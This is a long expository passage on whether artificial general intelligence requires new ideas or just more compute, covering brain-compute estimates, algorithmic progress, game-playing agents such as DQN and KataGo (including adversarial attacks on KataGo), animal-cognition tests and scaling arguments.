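The most thorough estimate since Moravec's is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compares four methods of estimating the computation needed, which he counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as additions or multiplications on numbers with a decimal point.

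The mechanistic method estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 1 times per second. This makes 10^13 to 10^15 crossings per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

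The functional method takes the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex, the other candidate, does.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith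 doesn't consider this argument airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed that bound.

The fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, works from how much information the brain's parts can send to one another.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He is estimating an amount that would be sufficient, so a more efficient design might need much less. He also warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

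### A lifetime of brain activity and a training run

Running a trained system takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec's forecasts were about the computation needed to run a system. For a system that has to learn, it is fairer to compare the computation used in training with all the computation a person's brain does while they grow up.

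A brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times as much, and that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lifetimes |
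|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

Both sides of the dispute can cite the middle row. To a pessimist, it suggests that today's algorithms are wasteful, because a person becomes generally competent with a fraction of the computation. On this view, a much better way of learning must exist, but nobody has found it.

Some of the apparent waste has a more ordinary explanation. In a comment on a post about hardware requirements by the researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader compared GPT-3 with the brain's language areas. By his figures, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and those areas use perhaps 10^22 while a person grows up, but GPT-3 also saw almost a thousand times as much text as a person does. He argued that developers have plenty of text but little memory on their chips, so they train a small network for a long time,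 whereas a brain has plenty of synapses but little experience, so it uses a large network and learns more from each example. On this account, much of the difference in compute comes from a trade-off that engineers already understand. The section on learning from few examples returns to the difference in data, which is harder to explain.

A second possibility is that the estimate of the brain's computing power is too low. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, GPT-4's training used about as much computation as six years of brain activity, which doesn't seem excessive. If it performs 10^21, which Carlsmith considers unlikely but doesn't exclude, a thirty-year lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

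Alternatively, the calculation may leave out evolution, which "trained" the brain for hundreds of millions of years before anyone was born. Evolution cannot have passed on a fully trained network, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits, as Moravec points out, while he puts the capacity of the brain's synapses at about 100 trillion bytes. It could have passed on a good layout for the network, some instincts and, above all, a good learning rule, which take up much less room. But pessimists say a good learning rule is what AI is missing. If evolution mainly contributed things of this kind, its counterpart in AI is the work of researchers trying out designs, and the computation it required shouldn't be counted as part of a single training run.

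Training a language model and growing up also produce different abilities. A language model knows more than any thirty-year-old about the combination of law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, but it has never learned to ride a bicycle. The ratio of 20 or 500 is therefore not a measure of inefficiency. The calculation does support the weaker claim that, over most of Carlsmith's range, the largest training runs already use more arithmetic than a person's brain performs in growing up. Anyone who says the runs are still too small needs a reason other than the amount of computation the brain does.

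### Memory, bandwidth and a gaming card

Byrnes goes much further. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he describes 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound on what general intelligence needs. A single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13. His estimate assumes an undiscovered algorithm that does what the brain does without copying it neuron by neuron. It covers running such a system, and he mostly leaves aside the compute needed to train it.

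The commenters mainly objected that arithmetic is the wrong thing to count. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it can reuse each weight many times after fetching it from memory. A single brain-like system thinking one thought after another would use each weight once and then need the next. One commenter estimated that this would require about a byte of memory traffic per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes per second, while the card can move about 10^12. By that estimate, one such system would need 100 cards, with 99% of their arithmetic capacity unused.

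Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, included storage in his estimate. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, which requires 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. In theory 17 data-centre chips could handle that, though in practice it might take 48. But at one byte per connection the weights fill 68 terabytes, and 48 chips hold only about 5% of that. He therefore estimated that 960 chips would be needed, costing perhaps $50 million in total. That is far more than the price of a gaming card, but he said an AI company could easily afford it.

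Byrnes replied that these figures assume a computer must keep one number for every synapse. The brain may represent an idea as a scattered set of active neurons drawn from a huge pool, whereas a programmer could give the idea a serial number. He doubted that people store thousands of gigabytes of information about the world, and asked those who think so to say what the information is. The first commenter answered that efficient circuits often store things redundantly to run faster, so a large memory can help the brain do less calculation. Neither of them can prove his point without knowing the brain's algorithm. The practical range therefore runs from one card to about a thousand data-centre chips, but large AI companies can afford even the top of it.

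Carlsmith makes the same reservation about his own figures, which assume that memory and communication keep up with the arithmetic. Companies run many copies of a language model together so that the copies can share each fetch of the weights from memory, which works because their weights are identical. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, as people do, the weights would diverge and the copies could share much less. So hardware that is ample for today's fixed models could be less ample for the kind of learner that many pessimists call for.

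Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects biological comparisons altogether. He argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can learn little about one from how much the other consumes. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast that general intelligence would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. In his view, the compute needed for AI falls as its designers learn more. McCarthy had raised a related objection in 1976, that evolution can produce only some of the designs available to an engineer.

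This objection is strong against Moravec's original method, which predicted the arrival of general intelligence from the year when chips would match the brain. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who claims only that a certain amount of compute is probably enough if the software is right. The brain is at least one working example of general intelligence with limited compute, but we cannot infer from it how long people will take to find the software or how much compute they will use while looking.

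### Do ideas work without compute?

In McCarthy's view, ideas and hardware are separate ingredients, so a good enough idea would have worked on the computers of 1977. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some of the best evidence on whether the two are separate. They start from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. They investigated which ideas had produced the gain, and whether it was the same for small models as for large ones.

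They measure the gain from a new idea with a multiplier *f*(*C*). The new method needs compute *C*/*f*(*C*) to match the old method's performance with compute *C*. If an idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, *f* is constant, but for other ideas *f* grows with *C*. Suppose the error that training can remove falls as *C*^(-α) under the old method and as *C*^(-β) under the new one, with β larger than α. Then *f*(*C*) rises in proportion to *C*^(1 - α/β), so the idea is worth more to those with more compute.

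In the first set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern network, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total advantage of 21.7 times over an older type of network, but the improvements together delivered 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements the group had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

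The second set compared different kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the older kind, reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, compares all the words in a passage with one another, which makes it well suited to parallel chips. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But a Transformer with the later improvements removed scaled almost exactly like a modern one.

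Extending these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the overall trend for notable models (GPT-4 used far more), gives a 352-fold gain for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better balance between network size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the improvements that work equally well at every scale together give a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains when more compute is used.

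These results count against the literal version of McCarthy's claim, at least for known ideas. The 7.9-fold advantage applies at around 10^15 FLOP, and a machine doing a million operations per second would take more than 30 years to perform that many. If someone had sent the design of the Transformer back to Stanford in 1977, no one there could have trained one large enough to see its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about current research, where an important idea may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. In such cases, researchers need compute to find the idea as well as to use it.

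The same numbers also offer pessimists some support. One change of architecture accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, while the many small refinements that make up much of everyday research account for little. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend on rare new architectures. This looks more like reading (c) from the first section, a new idea inside deep learning, than like steady incremental work. Whether the Transformer was a fundamental insight or a good recombination of known parts remains a matter of taste.

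The largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the factor of 352 comes from extending the curves to budgets many thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change it a lot. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out changes in training data and the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since 2023.

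These results are also weaker evidence against McCarthy because researchers discovered all of these ideas while compute was growing rapidly, and kept the ones that made good use of the growth. An idea that worked very well on small machines but gained nothing from large ones might have attracted little attention. The experiments show that the known successes depend on scale, but Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm could still be an exception.

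### If the machines are waiting for an idea

If the pessimists are right that hardware is ample and one idea is missing, two consequences follow, neither of them especially reassuring.

If general intelligence depends on ideas nobody has had yet, nobody can say when it will arrive. One can extrapolate the price of chips, as Moravec did, but not the arrival of new insights. McCarthy concluded that the date was unpredictable because fundamental ideas were missing. A pessimist who agrees with him can consistently expect a long wait, but has no grounds for ruling out a short one.

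The second is that the arrival could be abrupt. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* asks what would happen if someone discovered the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. AI forecasters call this surplus a hardware overhang. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days requires chips that sustain about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, those chips can do enough arithmetic for about 58,000 human-level systems. If it takes 10^17, they can do enough for about 580. The memory objections would lower these numbers, but the chips would already be installed when the discovery came.

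Gundlach and colleagues' figures give some reason to expect a slower course. The Transformer was the most valuable idea of its period, and its advantage grew over several years as training budgets rose. But there was no hardware overhang in 2017, because nobody had the machines to exploit the Transformer fully. An equally scale-dependent idea discovered today could run immediately on existing machines. It might show a modest benefit in a small trial and then hundreds of times that benefit in the first full-sized run.

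An abrupt arrival of general intelligence also depends on only one idea being missing, and Russell listed several. If four insights are needed, each would probably improve AI noticeably when it came, and only the last would make general intelligence possible. In 1977 McCarthy, whom Russell quotes, said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

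## Agents that match humans in games and animals in simple tests

One way to test whether general intelligence requires a breakthrough or two on the scale of Einstein's is to see how far existing ideas go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, made the best-known early attempt, using video games from the 1970s and 1980s. A single learning method reached human level on a fixed set of tasks, and people have argued since about what that meant.

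### The Atari agent

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven Atari 2600 games. The network received only the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the list of available actions. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

Two years later, DeepMind extended the agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, to 49 games. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half (29, according to DeepMind's *Nature* paper), it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester. On this scale, random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, so if random play earns 200 points and the tester 1,000, an agent that earns 800 is at 75%.

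The network's input was the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. Using several frames let the network detect which way things were moving. The network's output was one number for each available action, an estimate of the points the agent would earn if it took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. These numbers are called action values and written *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the recent screens and *a* is the action. The agent usually took the action with the highest value, but sometimes acted at random to discover alternatives.

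Nobody knows the correct action values in advance, so the network has to learn them from its own experience. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the network values "left" at 5.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick and the score rises by 1. On the next screen, the network values the available actions at 4.0, 6.0 and 5.0. Moving left now seems to have been worth the point just earned plus the best value on offer afterwards. In symbols, the target is

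*y* = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next screen, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. The old estimate was 1.4 too low, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the output for "left" closer to 6.4.

The target includes one of the network's own estimates, which are useless early in training. But it also includes the actual reward, and repeated updates pass that reward's value back from the moment a brick breaks to the earlier moments when the paddle had to start moving.

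Learning this way can easily become unstable, partly because consecutive frames are so similar. DQN therefore stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind turned experience replay off, performance dropped severely.

Most of these ingredients already existed. About twenty years earlier, TD-Gammon had reached superhuman level at backgammon by a similar method. Early attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Mnih and colleagues showed that two decades of better hardware, together with modern networks, could make the method work beyond backgammon. This is a good example of reading (b), in which scale and recombined techniques make an apparently failed approach work.

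DQN needed far more practice than a person, though. It played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, more than 450 times as long as the roughly two hours the human tester practised. The comparison is a little unfair because, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out, someone new to Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. But a person's earlier experience helps with every game, while DQN had to learn each one from scratch.

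### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind next worked on Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to search exhaustively.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, combined learning with search. One network proposed promising moves after training first on millions of positions from games between strong human players and then on games against itself. Another network estimated who was winning. The program used both to look ahead, spending most of its time on lines of play that repeatedly led to good positions. AlphaGo added planning, which DQN lacked, but it relied on human examples and on a program that encoded the rules.

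AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself, using the same algorithm for all three games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the training loop. The network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses these to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the outcome of the search and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game.

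Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. The program searches 100 positions, and 70 of them follow move B because B keeps leading to good positions. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 30% for A and 70% for B. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can find even better moves.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, searched ahead without using the rules of the game. AlphaZero had needed an exact simulator of the game to do this. MuZero learned a model from experience that predicted only what mattered for choosing a move: the reward, the promising actions and the value of the resulting situation. The same method could therefore play both board games and Atari games. It still practised on the real game, which supplied the score and the legal moves.

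### A general method or a general agent

Optimists saw a few general methods replace decades of specialised work. Kumaran and Hassabis emphasised that DQN used the same network design and settings for every game. Nobody had programmed its best strategy in Breakout, which was to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. Each successor needed less help from people. The first no longer needed human games, and the next no longer needed a simulator for planning.

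Pessimists replied that the method was general but the agents were not. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. Likewise, the AlphaZero network that played chess could not play Go. Each new game required training a new network.

They also objected that games suit this kind of learner unusually well, because the rules never change, the score is exact and the player can start again millions of times without penalty. DQN did badly when points were rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and collect a key before scoring anything, and DQN scored nothing. If the first points required one particular sequence of ten actions, with 18 options for each, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

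Some of the credit for DQN's success belongs to its designers' knowledge of what screens look like, so the claim that nobody had hand-coded anything needs some qualification. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, investigated how much DQN owed to assumptions built into its network, such as the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the screen. They built the most important of these into simple linear features and reported state-of-the-art results without a deep network.

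### Breakout with a wall in the middle

Small changes to a game should confuse an agent that has only memorised good responses to familiar screens. Kansky, Silver and colleagues tested this at the company Vicarious AI in *Schema Networks* (2017). They trained agents on ordinary Breakout, then changed the layout without changing how the ball moved or what earned rewards. They said that people have no trouble with such changes, but they did not test any people.

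Kansky and colleagues tested A3C, a successor to DQN in which several copies of the agent play at once and share what they learn. They compared it with their own Schema Network, which learns explicit cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans backwards from target rewards. The table gives average scores on layouts that neither system had trained on.

| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object information | Schema Network |
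|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard layout, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. The A3C figures average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's average all five, so this selection favoured A3C.

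The comparison still has serious weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much of its poor performance was due to the changes to the game. They trained it on 200,000 frames, while DQN's 38 days of play at 60 frames per second come to about 200 million. Their own system received the objects with each part already labeled, so it did not have to identify them from pixels.

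Another of their tests avoids the problem of short training, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. The bad bricks appeared in random places during training, but in the test they were all on one side. An agent that had learned that colour determines the reward should aim at the other side. A3C averaged −3.80 from the picture alone and 1.55 with object information, against 5.77 for the Schema Network. Scores varied by several points from game to game, so this result is only suggestive.

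When developers can anticipate the kind of change, they can train the agent on many layouts. An agent trained with paddles at ten heights will probably cope with an eleventh. But part of the objection remains, because the agent would still depend on its designers to foresee the variation.

### How an amateur's opponent beat a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by AlphaZero's method with some improvements. Its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip, so too little training can't explain what happened to it.

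Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so its training did not require it to become good at Go in general.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Adding a simple rule about passing fixed this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. So Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the repaired program.

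This second adversary lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the whole group. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate fell only very late, often one move before the capture.

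Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

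KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games with a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, used in later versions of KataGo, was training on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a relative of the networks in language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness. They trained a new adversary against each finished program.

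| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any practice on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against a determined attack, though the percentages don't show a steady trend, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and some programs searched more deeply. All the winning adversaries in the table used rings. The rings varied in size and in the stones inside them, but human players found these differences trivial. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at a lower level of search, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no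 reason.

The defences had some effect, and each took much less computation than the attack it was meant to stop. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. More search also helped. One new adversary beat the program from that experiment in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, but apparently no one has published a test of whether newly trained adversaries can still beat them.

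This is better evidence for the pessimists than the Breakout experiment. A beginner who hears about the trick can avoid it, but KataGo could not reliably avoid it even after a great many examples. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. For instance, a method that passes information between neighbouring stones could go round a ring and count the same source of safety twice. It would give the right answer in nearly every ordinary game, so practice would rarely correct it.

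The contest was arguably unfair, since the adversary played enormous numbers of games against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, as a human champion would have. That is a reasonable defence of KataGo's strength, but it concedes that KataGo cannot learn during use, a limitation discussed in a later section. The fault may also lie in self-play and have little to do with neural networks. An agent whose only opponent is itself may never see a position that both players misjudge in the same way. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause and suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy.

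### Two hours of practice

Researchers have made much more progress on the complaint about unlimited practice. The standard test, Atari 100k, allows an agent 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, on each of 26 games. A person needs about that long to become reasonably good, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

In 2023, an agent called BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") scored above human level on average under this limit, as The Decoder reported. DQN had needed hundreds of times as much play. Like DQN, BBF learned directly from rewards, so incremental work on a known method closed this particular gap.

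An average across games can hide failures, however, because a very high score on one game can make up for low scores on several others. An agent at 15%, 15% and 300% of human level averages 110%. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), a successor to BBF averaged 1,204.5 points on the game Alien, where the human score is 7,128.0 and random play earns 184.8. That puts the agent at (1,204.5 − 184.8) / (7,128.0 − 184.8), or about 15% of human level. On Amidar, it was at about 16%. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also counts how many of the 26 games each agent plays better than the human reference, which reveals failures that an average can hide.

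These agents need less play partly because they do more computation for each minute of it. EMERALD, the agent in the 2025 world-modelling work, learns a model that predicts what will happen next in a game and then practises inside that model. On Breakout, it took 17 hours on a gaming graphics card to learn from less than two hours of play, while two earlier agents of the same general kind took 27 and 75 hours. The extra computation is worthwhile when play is expensive, as it is for a robot that can break things.

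Agents that reach human scores after two hours of play show that deep reinforcement learning does not always need months of practice, but they do not show that it learns the way people do. Researchers have been refining their methods on the same 26 games for years, and an agent that reaches human level on one game has to learn the next from scratch.

### One agent for many games

The other complaint was that each game needed its own network, and for some years broader success on the Atari games didn't change that. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed human level on all 57 games in the usual collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) attributes this to a combination of techniques, including episodic memory, which can help an agent notice when it has reached somewhere new. But Agent57 still learned each game separately,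 and the game that took longest required nearly 80 billion frames, or roughly 40 years of play.

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was one network with one set of weights. It played Atari games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, and it reached at least half of expert level on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of other agents, most of which had specialised in one task. Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but the specialists had already done the practice needed to develop them, and half of expert level is a lenient standard.

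DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, comes closer to what the pessimists asked for. It follows instructions in ordinary language in a range of 3D video games, using the screen image as input and a virtual keyboard and mouse to act. DeepMind reported that, in its own tests, SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and could carry out instructions in games it had not trained on. Following an instruction such as "find a campfire" is much easier than mastering a game, but the DQN of 2015 could not take instructions in language.

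The improvement comes from Gemini, the Google language model on which SIMA 2 is built. Gemini had already learned about campfires, tools and video games from text and pictures, which gives SIMA 2 something like the earlier experience a person brings to Breakout. So the most general game-playing agents now get much of their generality from a language model, and the case for reinforcement learning from scratch, as in DQN and AlphaZero, has advanced much less.

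### Tests from animal cognition

Anyone who trains on a game for long enough may do well without understanding it. Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with a similar problem. A rat that finds food in a maze may know where the food is or may only have learned which way to turn, and psychologists can find out which with a carefully designed experiment.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapted experiments of this kind for artificial agents. An agent moves around a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes, and tries to reach food within a time limit. It sees the arena from the ground, as an animal would. The tasks look very easy to a person:

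- **Detours.** Food lies behind a transparent barrier, and the agent has to move away from it in order to get round.
- **Object permanence.** Food rolls out of sight behind a wall, and the agent has to look for it there.
- **Spatial elimination.** The agent cannot see the food but can see every place except one where it might be, so it should go to that one.
- **Tool use.** The food is out of reach until the agent pushes or pulls something else.

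The designers released the arena in 2019 for a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics and kept the test tasks secret until it was over (*The Animal-AI Environment*, 2023, which describes a later version). Competitors knew which objects might appear and could build any practice tasks they liked. Their agents could not practice on the test itself, which was one advantage Atari agents had. The winning entries scored below 50%.

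In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the competing programs with 52 children aged six to ten, who did the same tasks in the form of a video game. The programs did about as well as the children on simple navigation, but much worse on detours, object permanence and spatial elimination. Children of every age group beat the programs, including the two best in the competition, on most of the tests. Both the children and the programs did badly at tool use.

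This comparison has the same flaw as the one with Atari testers, but to a greater degree. A six-year-old has spent years watching objects disappear behind other objects, while the programs had been trained only in the arena. The result shows that the methods of 2019 did not produce this kind of common sense from a modest amount of practice in a simulator. It does not show whether the same methods could produce it from experience closer to a child's.

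Language models offer a partial check, because their training text at least describes many hidden objects. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues connected several of that year's leading models to the arena. The models received pictures and replied with simple movement commands. They completed some of the tasks without special training, which no earlier game-playing agent could have done, but the children still outperformed them.

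A model may fail such a task because it does not predict that the food is behind the wall, or because it predicts this but turns 30 degrees too far on the way there. It is impossible to tell which from low scores alone, and everyday physical skill is a separate difficulty for AI. The models of 2024 are also well behind today's. GPT-6 Astra's results on interactive puzzles suggest that newer models would do better, but no Animal-AI scores seem to have been published for the models of 2026. The test would be cheap to repeat, but its tasks are now public, so a repeat would need new ones in case a model had been trained on text about the originals.

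## Language models and the case for scaling

Most of the evidence that optimists cite comes from language models like the one inside SIMA 2. In 2023 the best models could do software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and by 2026 they could do some that take a working day or more. Several optimists had given reasons to expect such progress before it happened.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known historical argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. A typical research project is too short for computers to improve much, so adding knowledge by hand looks like the only way to get better results. This helps at first, but within a slightly longer period computing power grows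 enormously, and somebody with a simpler method that can use it overtakes the hand-built system.

Sutton gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with deep networks. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

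Sutton's four examples make a good argument against putting facts about chess or grammar into a program by hand, but a weaker argument that no new ideas are needed, because the winning methods relied on new ideas such as self-play and statistical models of speech. Sutton also notes that vision networks kept some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. A pessimist who thinks a better general learning method is needed can therefore accept all four examples.

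Language models also do not fit neatly with Sutton's bitter lesson. They scale with computation, but they learn from text that people wrote. Sutton wanted agents that can discover as people do, not agents that contain "what we have discovered". AlphaZero meets that standard better than GPT-3 does.

### Prosaic AI and the scaling hypothesis

In 2016 Paul Christiano described what optimists now expect as "prosaic" AGI, a system that would match human behaviour without revealing anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it from known techniques, with more computing power and a great deal of adjustment. Christiano thought the chance of this was above 10%, and considerably higher if powerful AI came soon. He pointed out that learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand how to think.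 He was mainly arguing that safety researchers should prepare for prosaic AGI, and even a modest probability was enough to justify doing so.

Prosaic AGI corresponds to reading (b), scaling plus incremental changes. The scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen set out in 2020, gives scale a larger role. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026), a critic, describes a strong version in which the statistical regularities of a large and varied enough dataset already contain the structure of general intelligence, and a large enough network will extract it.

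Training a network to predict text rewards almost any ability that people use when they write, provided that the network is large enough to acquire it and the text contains enough examples. For instance, following the clues in a detective story helps to predict the last line, where the inspector names the murderer, and knowing some mathematics helps to predict the next line of a correct proof.

Kriuk accepts that scale has enabled language models to handle an enormous range of tasks. He objects that they cannot change their own structure to suit a problem, so a network stays the same even when the task suits a decision tree. That seems a poor test of generality, since people don't rebuild their brains for each task either, and a language model can write and run a program that contains a decision tree. His point about human labour is better, since people still choose the data, rewards and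 tests for every new model.

### The scaling law, term by term

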